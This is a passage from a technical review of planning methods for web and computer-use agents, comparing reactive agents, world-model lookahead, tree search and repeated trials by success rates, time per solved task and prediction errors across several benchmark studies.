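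WebDreamer took almost the same number of actions as the reactive agent but 2.0 to 2.8 times as long. Its predictions and scores added 20 to 29 seconds to every step, all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o, so a faster model would reduce the delay. A faster model would also speed up tree search, but it would not reduce the time the search spends resetting the site and repeating clicks.

The success rates are much less certain than the times. Tree search beat WebDreamer by seven tasks out of 233, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. WebDreamer's lead of 13 tasks over the reactive agent is stronger evidence of a real difference, but luck could also explain part of it. The data are compatible with Gu and colleagues' claim that WebDreamer is competitive with tree search, but also with tree search being clearly better.

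### Time per solved task

A method that takes longer can still be the cheaper one if it solves enough additional tasks. On the classifieds site, the reactive agent spent 68.3 seconds on each of 56 tasks, or about 3,825 seconds in total, and solved ten of them. That is 382 seconds per solved task. The same calculation for every site gives:

| Site | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
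| Classifieds | 382 s | 791 s | 2,797 s |
| Forum | 585 s | 1,338 s | 4,711 s |
| Shop | 454 s | 682 s | 2,714 s |
| All three | 465 s | 842 s | 3,160 s |

The reactive agent has the lowest value on this measure on every site, and tree search has by far the highest. Lookahead comes closest to the reactive agent on the shopping site, where it solved the most additional tasks and added the least time.

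The extra time per additional solved task is more useful for choosing between the methods. On the classifieds site, WebDreamer took 115 seconds longer per task than the reactive agent and solved three more tasks, or about 36 extra minutes per additional success. Tree search took 681 seconds longer per task and solved five more, or about two hours and seven minutes per additional success. Each percentage point of added success took 22 extra seconds per task with WebDreamer and 76 with tree search.

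Even the 76-second figure overstates the value of tree search as an upgrade from lookahead. On this site, moving from WebDreamer to tree search gained two tasks and took another 31,700 seconds, or about 4.4 hours per additional task. Someone who already has a lookahead agent would face this longer time per task because lookahead already completes the tasks that take less time.

These figures rest on very few tasks. If WebDreamer had solved 12 classifieds tasks instead of 13, the added time per additional success would have risen from 36 minutes to 54. The figures also depend on the model. When Shen and colleagues reran WebDreamer with Qwen3-VL-Plus in 2026, it solved as many VisualWebArena tasks as the reactive agent, so the added time produced no additional successes.

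The reactive agent's low time per success, 382 seconds, also doesn't apply to every task. The agent failed 46 of the 56 classifieds tasks, and running it again would solve only some of those. A user who needs a particular task that the agent nearly always fails can't expect to get it done in that time.

### Newer agents

Both studies compared lookahead with a tree search that other methods have since outperformed. Using the same model, GPT-4o, the WebOperator system by Dihan and colleagues solved 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. Their paper also lists two earlier tree-search agents that used GPT-4o, Branch-n-Browse at 35.8% and WebPilot at 37.2%. A public tracker of WebArena results lists a small model, with nine billion parameters, at 42.1%. All these scores are far above 16.6% and 19.2%, so the difference between those two results now matters little.

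The time ratio of 5.3 may also be out of date, because WebOperator backtracks without resetting the site and a new timing against it could give a much lower ratio. Dihan and colleagues count their budget in steps, which can't be converted to seconds. The obvious next experiment is to replace the tree search in WebOperator with a world model, keep its strong underlying agent, and run and time both versions on the same tasks.

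The best recent timing comparison of tree search and repeated trials comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compared a Monte Carlo tree search with Agent S3, which runs each task three times and keeps the best run, using GPT-5-mini for both. Tree search solved 64.27% of the tasks and best-of-three solved 54.29%, consistent with 232 and 196 of 361 tasks.

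Agent Alpha took an average of 1,116.5 seconds per solved task, about 3.6 times as long as Agent S3's 313.4 seconds. These averages cover only the tasks each agent solved and exclude system startup time. If failed tasks took as long as solved ones, the search added about 2.2 hours of running time for each of its 36 additional successes. On Gu and colleagues' 233 tasks, tree search added 2.4 hours per additional success over the reactive agent. The baselines and benchmarks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but tree search still seems to need a lot of time per additional success, even with newer models.

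Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 had failed, but its net gain was 36 tasks, so it must have failed about 20 that Agent S3 had solved. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs. Because each agent solved tasks that the other failed, an agent with both methods would solve more than either alone, provided that it could tell which result to trust.

The best evidence on lookahead from a newer model comes from the phone agent by Cao and colleagues, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. It solved 63.2% of its tasks when it predicted one action one step ahead. The best setting, with three actions per page and two steps ahead, solved 65.8% but took 58% more time per step. The slowest setting considered five actions per page and solved 65.2%. Predicting one action one step ahead seems to give this agent most of the benefit of lookahead, though the differences between settings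 are small enough that their exact ranking could be due to chance.

### Planners that leave the environment alone

Several 2026 studies measure compute instead of time and find that planning over a compact description can take very little compute. Their environments are simpler than a website, so the results are hard to transfer.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that perceive their surroundings through images. The agent first looks around and builds a short description of what matters for the task, then uses it to compare complete plans without requesting new images. This planning agent needed four to six images per task, while an agent that interacted directly with its surroundings needed 13 to 34. The planning agent also generated up to four times fewer tokens than a model of the same size that reasoned at length before acting.

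That last comparison addresses a gap in the web studies, none of which gave the reactive agent as much text for reasoning as the lookahead agent. Here the long reasoning used more tokens than the planner. Much of the planner's advantage comes from rules about which actions are possible in a given state, which rule out hopeless branches before the model uses tokens on them. Without those rules, the same search needed up to 1.5 times as many tokens. A web page gives an agent some of this information by listing its buttons, but the agent rarely knows which ones will work.

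The tests of *GATS*, a planner that looks up known rules before it calls a language model, are unusual in comparing a reactive agent, a tree search and a lookahead planner. The researchers created 100 planning puzzles with dead ends and limited resources. The reactive agent solved 64% of them with 13 model calls per puzzle. LATS, the Monte Carlo tree search, solved 70.7% with 17 calls per puzzle at a budget of five and 92% with 37 calls per puzzle at a budget of ten. GATS solved 84% and 100% at the same two budgets and made no model calls while planning.

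This result is limited evidence for lookahead, because GATS had the exact rules of every action, while the other two agents relied on Llama 3.2, a small model. A simple program that used the same rules and always chose the action that led closest to the goal also solved all 100 puzzles, without any model calls. The experiment shows that software with complete rules plans better than a weak language model without them, but websites don't come with such rules. The researchers project that in open-ended settings a language model would have to make about one prediction in ten, but they did not test this.

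*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that uses a learned world model and chooses at each step how many steps to imagine ahead, including none. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the agent solved 35.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. RAP, which runs a tree search over states it predicts itself, solved 27.9%, and a reactive agent solved 17.1%. On WebShop, the new agent scored 20.1%, the reactive agent 15.3% and RAP 11.3%.

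Neither RAP nor the new agent tries actions in the real environment before choosing one, so these results are evidence about how to use a world model, but they provide little evidence about whether to use one instead of testing actions in the real environment.

### Comparisons at a matched budget

No published study appears to compare all four methods at a matched budget. The studies that cover at least two methods and report some kind of cost overlap only in part:

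| Study | Reactive | Lookahead | Tree search | Repeated trials | Cost measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chae and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | Seconds and API cost, without the reactive agent |
| Gu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | Seconds and actions |
| Koh and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | Model compute, roughly equal at one setting |
| Cao and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | Seconds per step |
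| *Agent Alpha* | no | no | yes | yes | Seconds per solved task |
| *GATS* | yes | yes | yes | no | Model calls |

None of these studies compares lookahead with repeated trials. This is the most important gap for anyone building an agent, because both methods work without returning to an earlier page and can run mostly in parallel.

Which method wins can also depend on what the comparison holds equal. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) gives every method the same number of steps in the environment and reports model calls, tokens and waiting time separately. Its planner considers four actions per state and looks three steps ahead, so a full tree has 84 predicted states, none of which count as environment steps. Matching steps makes sense when real steps are scarce, as on a slow or dangerous system. If the methods were given equal tokens instead, the reactive agent could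 use them to think longer or to try the task many more times.

With a fixed compute budget, an agent can do worse with tree search than without it. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tested an agent on questions that require several linked searches, using the same mid-sized budget throughout. The baseline's answers matched the correct answer exactly 26.8% of the time. Organizing the same agent's work into a tree without scores to guide it lowered accuracy to 21.5%, because the agent spread its budget over dead ends. Scoring each step with a value function raised accuracy to 30.9%, about four points above the baseline.

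In Koh and colleagues' 2024 test, best-of-N levelled off after around seven runs, with a success rate roughly a fifth higher than a single run's. As a rough guess, if the same proportion held on Gu and colleagues' 233 tasks, seven runs would solve about 50, compared with 54 for WebDreamer and 61 for tree search. The seven attempts would take about 570 seconds per task if run one after another, nearly three times WebDreamer's 195 seconds. If run at the same time on seven copies of the site, they would take about 82 seconds, less than half of WebDreamer's time, plus the time to judge them.

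## Prediction errors and how far ahead to look

A lookahead agent uses its predictions only to rank a few candidate actions, so it can mispredict much of a page and still click the right thing. Suppose that, given the real results, the value function would score the three clicks in the blanket shop at 0.6 for the category link, 0.3 for "Add to cart" and 0 for "Buy now", which orders the $24.99 blanket. If the world model wrongly predicts that "Buy now" opens an order review page, that click's score rises to 0.5, but the agent still clicks the category link. If the world model also describes the category page so vaguely that the link's score drops to 0.45, the agent places the order.

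The agent's choice can't change as long as every score is off by less than half of the best action's lead. Here the lead is 0.3, so errors below 0.15 don't matter. Errors of any size are also harmless if they shift all the scores equally. For example, leaving the shop's footer out of every prediction has no effect on the choice, but leaving the $17.99 blanket out of the predicted category page may cause the agent to fail the task.

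### Matching the page or matching the decision

Researchers usually judge a text-based world model by how closely its predicted page matches the real one. Huang and colleagues tested whether such measures detect the errors that matter. They altered the text of real observations by removing either irrelevant content or the item the agent was about to act on. A useful measure should give a much worse score when the item is removed.

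| Measure (higher means a better prediction) | Irrelevant content missing | Needed item missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The two text measures and GPT-4o all ranked the two versions in the wrong order, because deleting one item changes only a few words. Exact matching gave both versions a score of zero.

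Behaviour consistency measures how much the predicted page changes an agent's next decision. Ideally, the agent would choose each action with the same probability on the predicted page $\hat{s}$ as on the real page $s$. Many commercial models don't reveal those probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used a stand-in. They took recorded tasks, in which the next action $a^*$ is known, and had a fixed open model, Qwen3-8B, estimate how likely that action is on each version of the page. The reward for a prediction is

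$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid s)\,\right|,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the action. If the tokens of "click the red blanket" have a typical probability of 0.8 on the real page and 0.2 on the predicted one, the gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The training uses $e^R$, which is 0.25 in this case and 1 for a perfect prediction. A predicted page that makes the right action too obvious gets the same penalty as one that hides it.

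Huang and colleagues took a world model trained to reproduce pages and trained it further with this reward. The share of WebShop pages it reproduced exactly rose from 79.1% to 79.2%. To test the effect on agents' behaviour, they had agents complete whole tasks in the simulated shop and replayed the same actions in the real one. Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks working directly in the real shop. Of those 29, the replayed actions solved 10 with the original world model and 14 with the retrained one. For GPT-5, the share of directly solved tasks that the replay also solved rose only from 73% to 74%.

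The extra training also reduced the simulator's false successes. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 real games but appeared to solve 85 of them in the original simulation and 19 after the retraining. False successes are a particular danger for lookahead because they raise the scores of bad actions.

When the agents used these world models to compare five candidate actions at each step, the retraining mattered much less:

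| Agent on 200 WebShop tasks | Reactive | Lookahead, original world model | Lookahead, retrained world model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

Lookahead with the original world model solved 19 more tasks than the reactive agent for Qwen3-8B and 14 more for GPT-4o. Retraining the world model added three more tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance. Some of the gain from lookahead may come from having several candidates to choose from, because the comparison lacks an agent that ranks five candidates without predictions. A world model that gets four pages in five exactly right seems to have been nearly good enough for choosing one click. The better world model made a bigger difference on the replayed tasks, which ran for about ten steps, at least for the weaker agents.

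### How wrong the predictions are

Chae and colleagues trained a world model because leading models of 2024 recognized the real next page only about 55% of the time, although GPT-4o chose actions much better when it saw the true results. The 55% figure is now out of date. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a similar test with 100 pairs of pages from WebArena. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose correctly 77% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored close to chance in the earlier test. Mei and colleagues took their pages from agents' runs and left out the first and last steps, while Chae and colleagues used tasks that people had carried out. The two teams may also have used different releases of the model. Scores on this kind of test depend heavily on how it is built.

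Picking the real page out of two is also easier than describing it. To score predicted descriptions, Chae and colleagues split the true description of each change into sentences and had GPT-4o check which ones appeared in the prediction. Their trained world model covered 43.0% of the true content, against 33.9% for GPT-4o and 33.5% for GPT-4o-mini. In their ablation, predictions from the untrained GPT-4o-mini gave the agent no benefit, while the trained model seemed to help a little, so nine or ten more points of coverage may be enough to make a useless world model mildly useful.

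Coverage has a blind spot, though. It counts true content that the prediction left out but not false content that the prediction added, and false content turned out to be the most common problem. Chae and colleagues had a computer science student sort 50 wrong predictions by type:

- In 42% of them, the world model invented content, such as products that the store doesn't sell.
- In 26%, it misjudged how part of the page works. It expected a search box to return the right results, for instance, although the agent had typed the new query after the old one without deleting it.
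- In 24%, the prediction was true but too generic to be useful, such as "a comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities".
- The remaining 8% included predictions that skipped ahead to a page several steps away.

These are shares of the errors, and the study doesn't report how often the world model made errors. Different types of error also affect the choice of action differently. A generic description fits almost any click, so it tends to make the scores more similar. An invented product can make a dead end score higher than the right page. In the blanket shop, an invented price on the category page would do no harm, since the category link is the right click, but an invented "sort by price" menu on the cart page might lead the agent to the wrong page.

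### Why errors grow with the horizon

When an agent looks several steps ahead, it bases each prediction on the page it predicted before. If a world model gets each step right 80% of the time, and its errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets three steps in a row right is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, or about one in two. For an agent comparing three candidates, the predictions for all three are right 51% of the time when it looks one step ahead, but only 13% of the time when it looks three steps ahead. For a three-step sequence to be right 80% of the time, each step would have to be right about 93% of the time.

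Assuming that errors are independent is probably too optimistic, because a model that has predicted the wrong page must then predict the result of clicking on something that doesn't exist. But many errors don't affect the ranking of actions, so an incorrectly predicted sequence can still lead to the correct click.

A worst-case result from reinforcement learning describes the same growth. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* uses it to motivate its method. If a model's one-step predictions are off by $\delta$, planning with that model can cost the agent up to a constant times

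$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.8$, about five steps matter and the multiplier is 25. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is ten steps and a multiplier of 100. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the possible loss.

Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer, using GPT-4o as its world model, performed best on their 100 live-website tasks when it looked one step ahead. It did worse at two and three steps, though still better than the reactive agent. They attributed the decline mainly to the imagined actions. To look two steps ahead, the model must propose a second action on a page that it has only predicted, and it tended to propose whatever would complete the task, even if the predicted page offered no such action. If the task is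 to find the cheapest blanket, for example, the model might imagine clicking "Add to cart" and then sorting by price, although a cart has no sorting menu. Every sequence then seems to lead to the cheapest blanket, so the value function no longer separates the good first click from the bad ones.

The possible gain from looking further ahead was also small. In the tree-search experiments by Koh and colleagues, which used real pages and therefore had no prediction errors, searching three steps deep instead of one added only 3.5 points. A world model has to predict the second and third steps quite accurately to keep any of that gain.

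Looking two steps ahead sometimes works better than looking one step ahead. When Mei and colleagues reran WebDreamer on selected tasks from WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, its performance improved from one step to two, then levelled off or declined with more steps. The phone agent by Cao and colleagues also did slightly better at two steps than at one.

### Simulating for width, executing for depth

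An agent can stop prediction errors from building up by mixing prediction with real actions. Chae and colleagues tried a hybrid search in which the world model compared several candidate actions at each step and the agent carried out the promising ones on the site, so every deeper step started from a real page. They varied the number of candidates (width) and the number of steps (depth).

| Candidates per step | One step deep | Two steps deep | Three steps deep |
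| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1% | not tested | 10.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 12.6% | not tested |
| 3 | 17.1% | not tested | 19.6% |
| 9 | 20.5% | not tested | not tested |

Chae and colleagues found that extra depth raised success by 2.5 to 3.6 points at every width they tested. But at what they count as the same exploration budget, nine candidates at one step did slightly better (20.5%) than three candidates at three steps (19.6%). The gap is too small to rank the two settings by success alone. The wide setting has a practical advantage because the agent never has to undo anything, whereas the hybrid search explores by clicking on the real site and could order a blanket that it later rejects.

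The comparison may also understate the value of depth. Many of the hybrid agent's failures were unrelated to planning. The numbers that identify buttons and links can change when a page reloads, so the agent could press the wrong element, or nothing, when it carried out an action sequence that had worked during the search. With a more stable way of identifying elements, the deeper search might have come out ahead.

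### Training on the site and reading the manual

The most direct remedy for bad predictions is training on the site where the agent will work, but with Dreamer-7B this added only about three solved tasks out of 233. More general training data also helped. Success on Mind2Web-Live rose steadily with the amount of data, though the gains shrank. On Online-Mind2Web, a small amount of data lowered success slightly before larger amounts raised it.

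R-WoM (Mei and colleagues) gives its world model relevant passages from software manuals and how-to sites. It searches about 30,000 passages, and a language model reorders the results by relevance. The top five go into the prompts that predict and judge the outcomes of actions. To look several steps ahead, the world model writes the whole imagined sequence in one stretch of reasoning, whereas WebDreamer alternates between calls that predict a page and calls that propose the next action.

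Mei and colleagues first checked how well models plan whole procedures without help. Their judge accepted a plan only if every step that the manual covers had the right element, place and order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 65% of the time without the manual and 95% with it, and the other two models improved from 50% to 90% and from 55% to 85%. Some of this improvement is expected, because the judge compared each plan with the kind of manual that the model had just read. A 65% pass rate can also reflect fairly accurate steps, since a five-step plan is entirely right 66% of the time if each step is independently right 92% of the time.

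Task success is better evidence. Mei and colleagues tested five models on the roughly 85 OSWorld tasks for which they had found a manual, and R-WoM came first with every one of them. The results for the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Input tokens, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | 59.1% | 29 million |
| Reactive, with manuals | 60.4% | 31 million |
| WebDreamer | 62.1% | 205 million |
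| R-WoM | 67.8% | 69 million |
| R-WoM, predicting only when unsure | 66.4% | 32 million |

The agent solved about one more task with manuals alone, two or three more with predictions alone, and seven or eight more with both. The numbers are small, but the same pattern held for Claude Sonnet 4. In the version of R-WoM that uses the least compute, the agent proposes several actions only when it is stuck or uncertain, and skips the world model if the proposals are equivalent. This removed 84% of the calls to the world model, and the agent solved about one fewer task.

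R-WoM also ranks the predicted results against each other, while WebDreamer scores each one separately. Ranking suits a method that needs only the order of the candidates, and it helps when several predictions all look "on track". Scoring the results separately lowered success by 2.4 to 2.9 points, or two to three tasks, with each of three models.

With manuals, the best horizon increased to about three steps, and success fell when the agent looked further ahead. This fits the explanation by Gu and colleagues, since a manual shows the world model which menus actually exist on the next page.

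R-WoM helps least on tasks that have no manual. For the remaining OSWorld tasks, which had none, Mei and colleagues had a language model write short guides from about 2,000 recorded runs of other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 49.3% with R-WoM, compared with 45.8% as a reactive agent and 46.4% with WebDreamer. The search can also return an irrelevant passage. For example, a request to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays returned instructions for formatting dates. Irrelevant passages seem to have done little harm, because WebDreamer also failed every task that R-WoM failed after such a search.

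A world model can learn from a manual that a search box keeps its old text, but not which blankets are in stock today. A manual should therefore help more with misjudged page elements than with invented content. Invented content was the larger group among the errors that Chae and colleagues sorted.

### Remembering facts from earlier attempts

An agent that attempts the same task repeatedly can collect the missing details itself. LWM-Planner, the agent in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, does this without training. After each attempt, a language model writes short facts that would have improved its predictions, such as "(1,0) is a hole". The program replays the attempt with each new fact in the world model's prompt and keeps the fact only if the predictions improve. On the next attempt, the agent reads the facts when it proposes actions, predicts their results and scores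 them.

The hole comes from a text version of Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid and loses by stepping on a hidden hole. In one run on a four-by-four grid, LWM-Planner fell into four different holes, wrote them down and reached the goal on its fifth attempt. A reactive agent kept stepping into the same holes and failed all 83 of its attempts.

In a test on the same game, looking further ahead did not make up for missing facts. Tree of Thoughts, a search method without stored facts, used 515 tokens per action at a depth of one and 4,945 at a depth of five, but its score stayed between about −51 and −62 at every depth. A score of 0 would have been reasonable for this game. A plain reactive agent with stored facts scored 2 using 1,162 tokens, and LWM-Planner scored 8 at a depth of two using 3,999.

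The difference between those last two scores is well within the margin of error, so nearly all the improvement in this game came from the facts. Facts also produced most of the gain on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The score there was total reward over a fixed number of steps, which favours agents that finish tasks quickly and often. The reactive agent scored 5.0, the reactive agent with facts 8.5, and LWM-Planner 10.4. But LWM-Planner used about 11 times as many tokens as the reactive agent with facts, and took 59 seconds per step instead of 13. It also solved fewer tasks, 91.8% against 98.5% for the reactive agent with facts, while the plain reactive agent solved all of them given enough attempts.

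A separate test of LWM-Planner's lookahead depth was largely inconclusive. Looking three steps ahead worked best on Frozen Lake, and looking one step ahead did much better than three on a small crafting game, but the margins of error were very wide.

Stored facts suit environments that stay the same between attempts. A hole in the grid doesn't move, but a blanket can sell out overnight, and a stored fact that it is in stock would then make the predictions worse. LWM-Planner discards facts that the next attempt contradicts, but in a real shop the agent could already have placed a wrong order by then.

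### Simulators written as programs

A language model can also write the world model as a computer program, which lets researchers run it next to the real environment and count its mistakes. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for four Atari games. They gave a language model a condensed selection of recorded moves and a file describing the game's objects and layout, and it wrote a complete simulator in Python. They tested several of these simulators on recorded moves that the language model had not seen and kept the most accurate.

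Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game full of ladders, ropes and enemies, Qwen3-Coder's simulator predicted 46% of unseen single moves correctly when the prompt contained 279 condensed moves. With 17 uncondensed moves, which took up the same space, it predicted 8% correctly.

To test how well the simulators could look ahead, Dong and colleagues saved the state of the real game before each decision. They then held each possible button for 8 or 16 frames in both the real game and the simulator, and counted a prediction as correct only if the player ended on exactly the same pixel. This test is strict because a one-frame error at the start can grow into a clear miss by the eighth frame. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio correctly predicted the outcome of 48.7% of the actions the agent chose. PoE-World, an earlier method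 that combines many small learned rules, did so for 0.3%.

Yet with Qwen3-Coder making the decisions, the agent reached five of the game's eight goals with either simulator, and also when a language model guessed the results without any program. It still reached only five when the previews came from the real game, so even perfect predictions didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4 reached all eight goals with real previews but only five with each of the three imperfect sources, whose accuracy ranged from 13% to 66%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached all eight with every source, including one whose predictions for its chosen actions were never right.

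Across all four games and five decision-making models, Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons between a more accurate and a less accurate source. The more accurate source won 16, lost 12 and tied 28. Dong and colleagues report that it did at least as well in 44 comparisons, a count that includes the ties, and conclude that accuracy is a useful proxy for success. Without the ties, its wins and losses are close to even.

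Average accuracy can mislead because a model may predict easy actions well and fail on the ones an agent most needs to compare. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model that guessed without a program was right 99% of the time when the player stood still and never when the player moved left or right. A web agent's world model could likewise look accurate because it predicts scrolling and menu links well, yet get "Buy now" wrong.

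The programs are also deterministic, so they can't represent enemies that move at random. A developer could test a program for the blanket shop against recorded clicks in the same way, but it still couldn't reliably predict the current stock or the customer's saved cards unless it could read the shop's database.

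## When simulating at each step is worth its cost

Running four times faster than tree search doesn't make a lookahead agent worth using if a reactive agent would have solved the same tasks. In several 2026 experiments, reactive agents did as well as agents that could simulate, in one case even when the simulations were exactly right.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine vision-language models a simulator they could call as a tool. The models attempted four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, walking through a home to a target, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The simulator carried out each proposed action in a copy of the current environment and showed the model the result, so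 its predictions were always correct.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it wasn't told about the simulator, so it acted as a reactive agent. In the second, it could choose to simulate an action or carry it out. In the third, it had to simulate before acting. The table compares average results for the first two conditions across all tasks (684, judging by the published percentages).

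| Model | Solved without simulator | Solved with optional simulator | Tasks in which it simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
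| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models gained, by one and two points, or roughly 7 and 14 tasks, which could be luck. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but each had only 64 tasks. Average success fell by 6 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8 for Llama-4-Maverick, although the paper's abstract mentions losses of up to 5%. Llama-4-Maverick's loss, about 55 tasks, is too large to be chance. Forced simulation lowered average success on all four types of task, and by more than optional simulation did.

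The abstract also reports that some agents simulated in fewer than 1% of cases, but that figure comes from a separate test on questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models almost never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. In the interactive tasks, every model simulated at least sometimes.

The agents misused about 15% of the predicted outcomes. Qian and colleagues, who sorted the cases with help from GPT-4o, found three weaknesses. Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, which could confirm a wrong guess but couldn't reveal a better option. They misread results. They also struggled to turn results into decisions, so some planned repeatedly without acting. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, though hard tasks may prompt more calls.

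Accurate predictions therefore help an agent only if it knows when to request them and how to use them. The Atari experiments also suggest this, since some models played no better with previews from the real game.

The result applies less directly to agents such as WebDreamer, where a program decides what to simulate and a value function scores each outcome separately. In this test, the model made those decisions itself, and the simulated results went into the same history as the real ones. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should propose several options, simulate each and compare them, which is close to what WebDreamer does. Their study left out Claude and Gemini because of cost, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may handle a simulator better.

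### WebWorld

A month later, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (*WebWorld*, 2026) tested lookahead in its usual form, with a much better world model than the early web agents had. They trained models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on more than a million recorded browsing sequences from the open web. The largest model's predicted pages were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4.1, as judged by GPT-4o.

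They then used WebWorld for lookahead with three candidate actions per step on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks.

| World model | Value function | How it compares the pages | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reactive agent) | None | | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | One at a time | 63.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | One at a time | 64.8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | In pairs | 64.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | In pairs | 65.5 |
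| WebWorld | GPT-5 | In pairs | 67.5 |
| WebWorld, with Monte Carlo tree search | GPT-4o | In pairs | 65.4 |
| WebWorld, only when the agent is unsure | GPT-4o | In pairs | 65.5 |

With GPT-4o as the value function, comparing pages in pairs gained 0.7 points, which Xiao and colleagues call substantial. The reactive score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so most of these differences are well within the noise. Ranking the outcomes against each other helped more in the R-WoM experiments. Tree search over the predicted pages didn't improve the score in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Simulating only when the agent was unsure scored the same as simulating at every step, which should reduce compute, although they don't report how many predictions it saved.

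The largest gain came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the value function. GPT-5 could also choose the action directly in one call, but the paper doesn't include that baseline. Predicting whole pages is also expensive. With the 4,000-token pages of the illustrative task, three predictions cost about 17 times as much as a reactive step. The difference would be smaller on MiniWoB, which has smaller pages.

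WebWorld tends to predict that any action the agent takes will succeed. This weakness is especially harmful for lookahead, because if every candidate appears to succeed, the value function has little basis for ranking them.

The same world model was far more useful for producing training data. Agents completed tasks on its simulated websites, and Xiao and colleagues trained small models on 8,000 of those runs. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB and from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, and Qwen3-14B improved from 15.1% to 24.3% on WebArena. The trained agents act without lookahead, so simulation is needed only to produce the training data. However, the 8B agent took about a quarter more steps per WebArena task than before training.

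Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for producing training data than for search while the agent works. Their comparison isn't quite fair to lookahead, because the training gains came from weak models with a lot of room to improve, while the reactive agent in the lookahead test scored 64.3, the same as GPT-4o. They did not test lookahead on the small models.

### Where lookahead beats the reactive agent

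The strongest evidence for lookahead comes from small models that answer questions by searching the web. In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two helper models, each with nine billion parameters, and used them unchanged with every agent. One, trained on 700,000 recorded tool calls, predicts what a search or page visit will return. The other, trained on recorded runs whose final answers were known to be right or wrong, scores the agent's history so far. The agent looks one step ahead and compares 4 to 32 actions.

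On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Qwen3.5-4B answered 13.6% of questions correctly as a reactive agent, 29.1% with four candidates per step and 41.7% with 32. Across six models with up to 35 billion parameters, agents using 32 candidates beat the reactive agent in 26 of 30 tests. Using 32 candidates also helped models with 122 and 397 billion parameters.

Unlike most of the earlier web studies, Zhou and colleagues also tested the same value function ranking the candidates without seeing any predictions. The table shows their GAIA results as correct answers out of 103 questions per model, converted from percentages. All rows except the first use four candidates.

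| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B | All eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive agent | 14 | 23 | 71 | 345 |
| Score the candidates directly | 24 | 32 | 75 | 394 |
| Score predicted results (lookahead) | 30 | 37 | 79 | 417 |
| Carry out all four and score real results | 40 | 47 | 74 | 444 |

Lookahead produced 72 more correct answers than the reactive agent. Of these, 49 came from having several candidates and a trained value function, and 23 came from the predictions. The predictions helped seven of the eight models and made no difference to the eighth, so their effect is probably real, but it is about a third of the total gain. Using real results instead of predictions would have added 50 answers over direct scoring, so the predictions captured a little under half of the gain an exact simulator offers.

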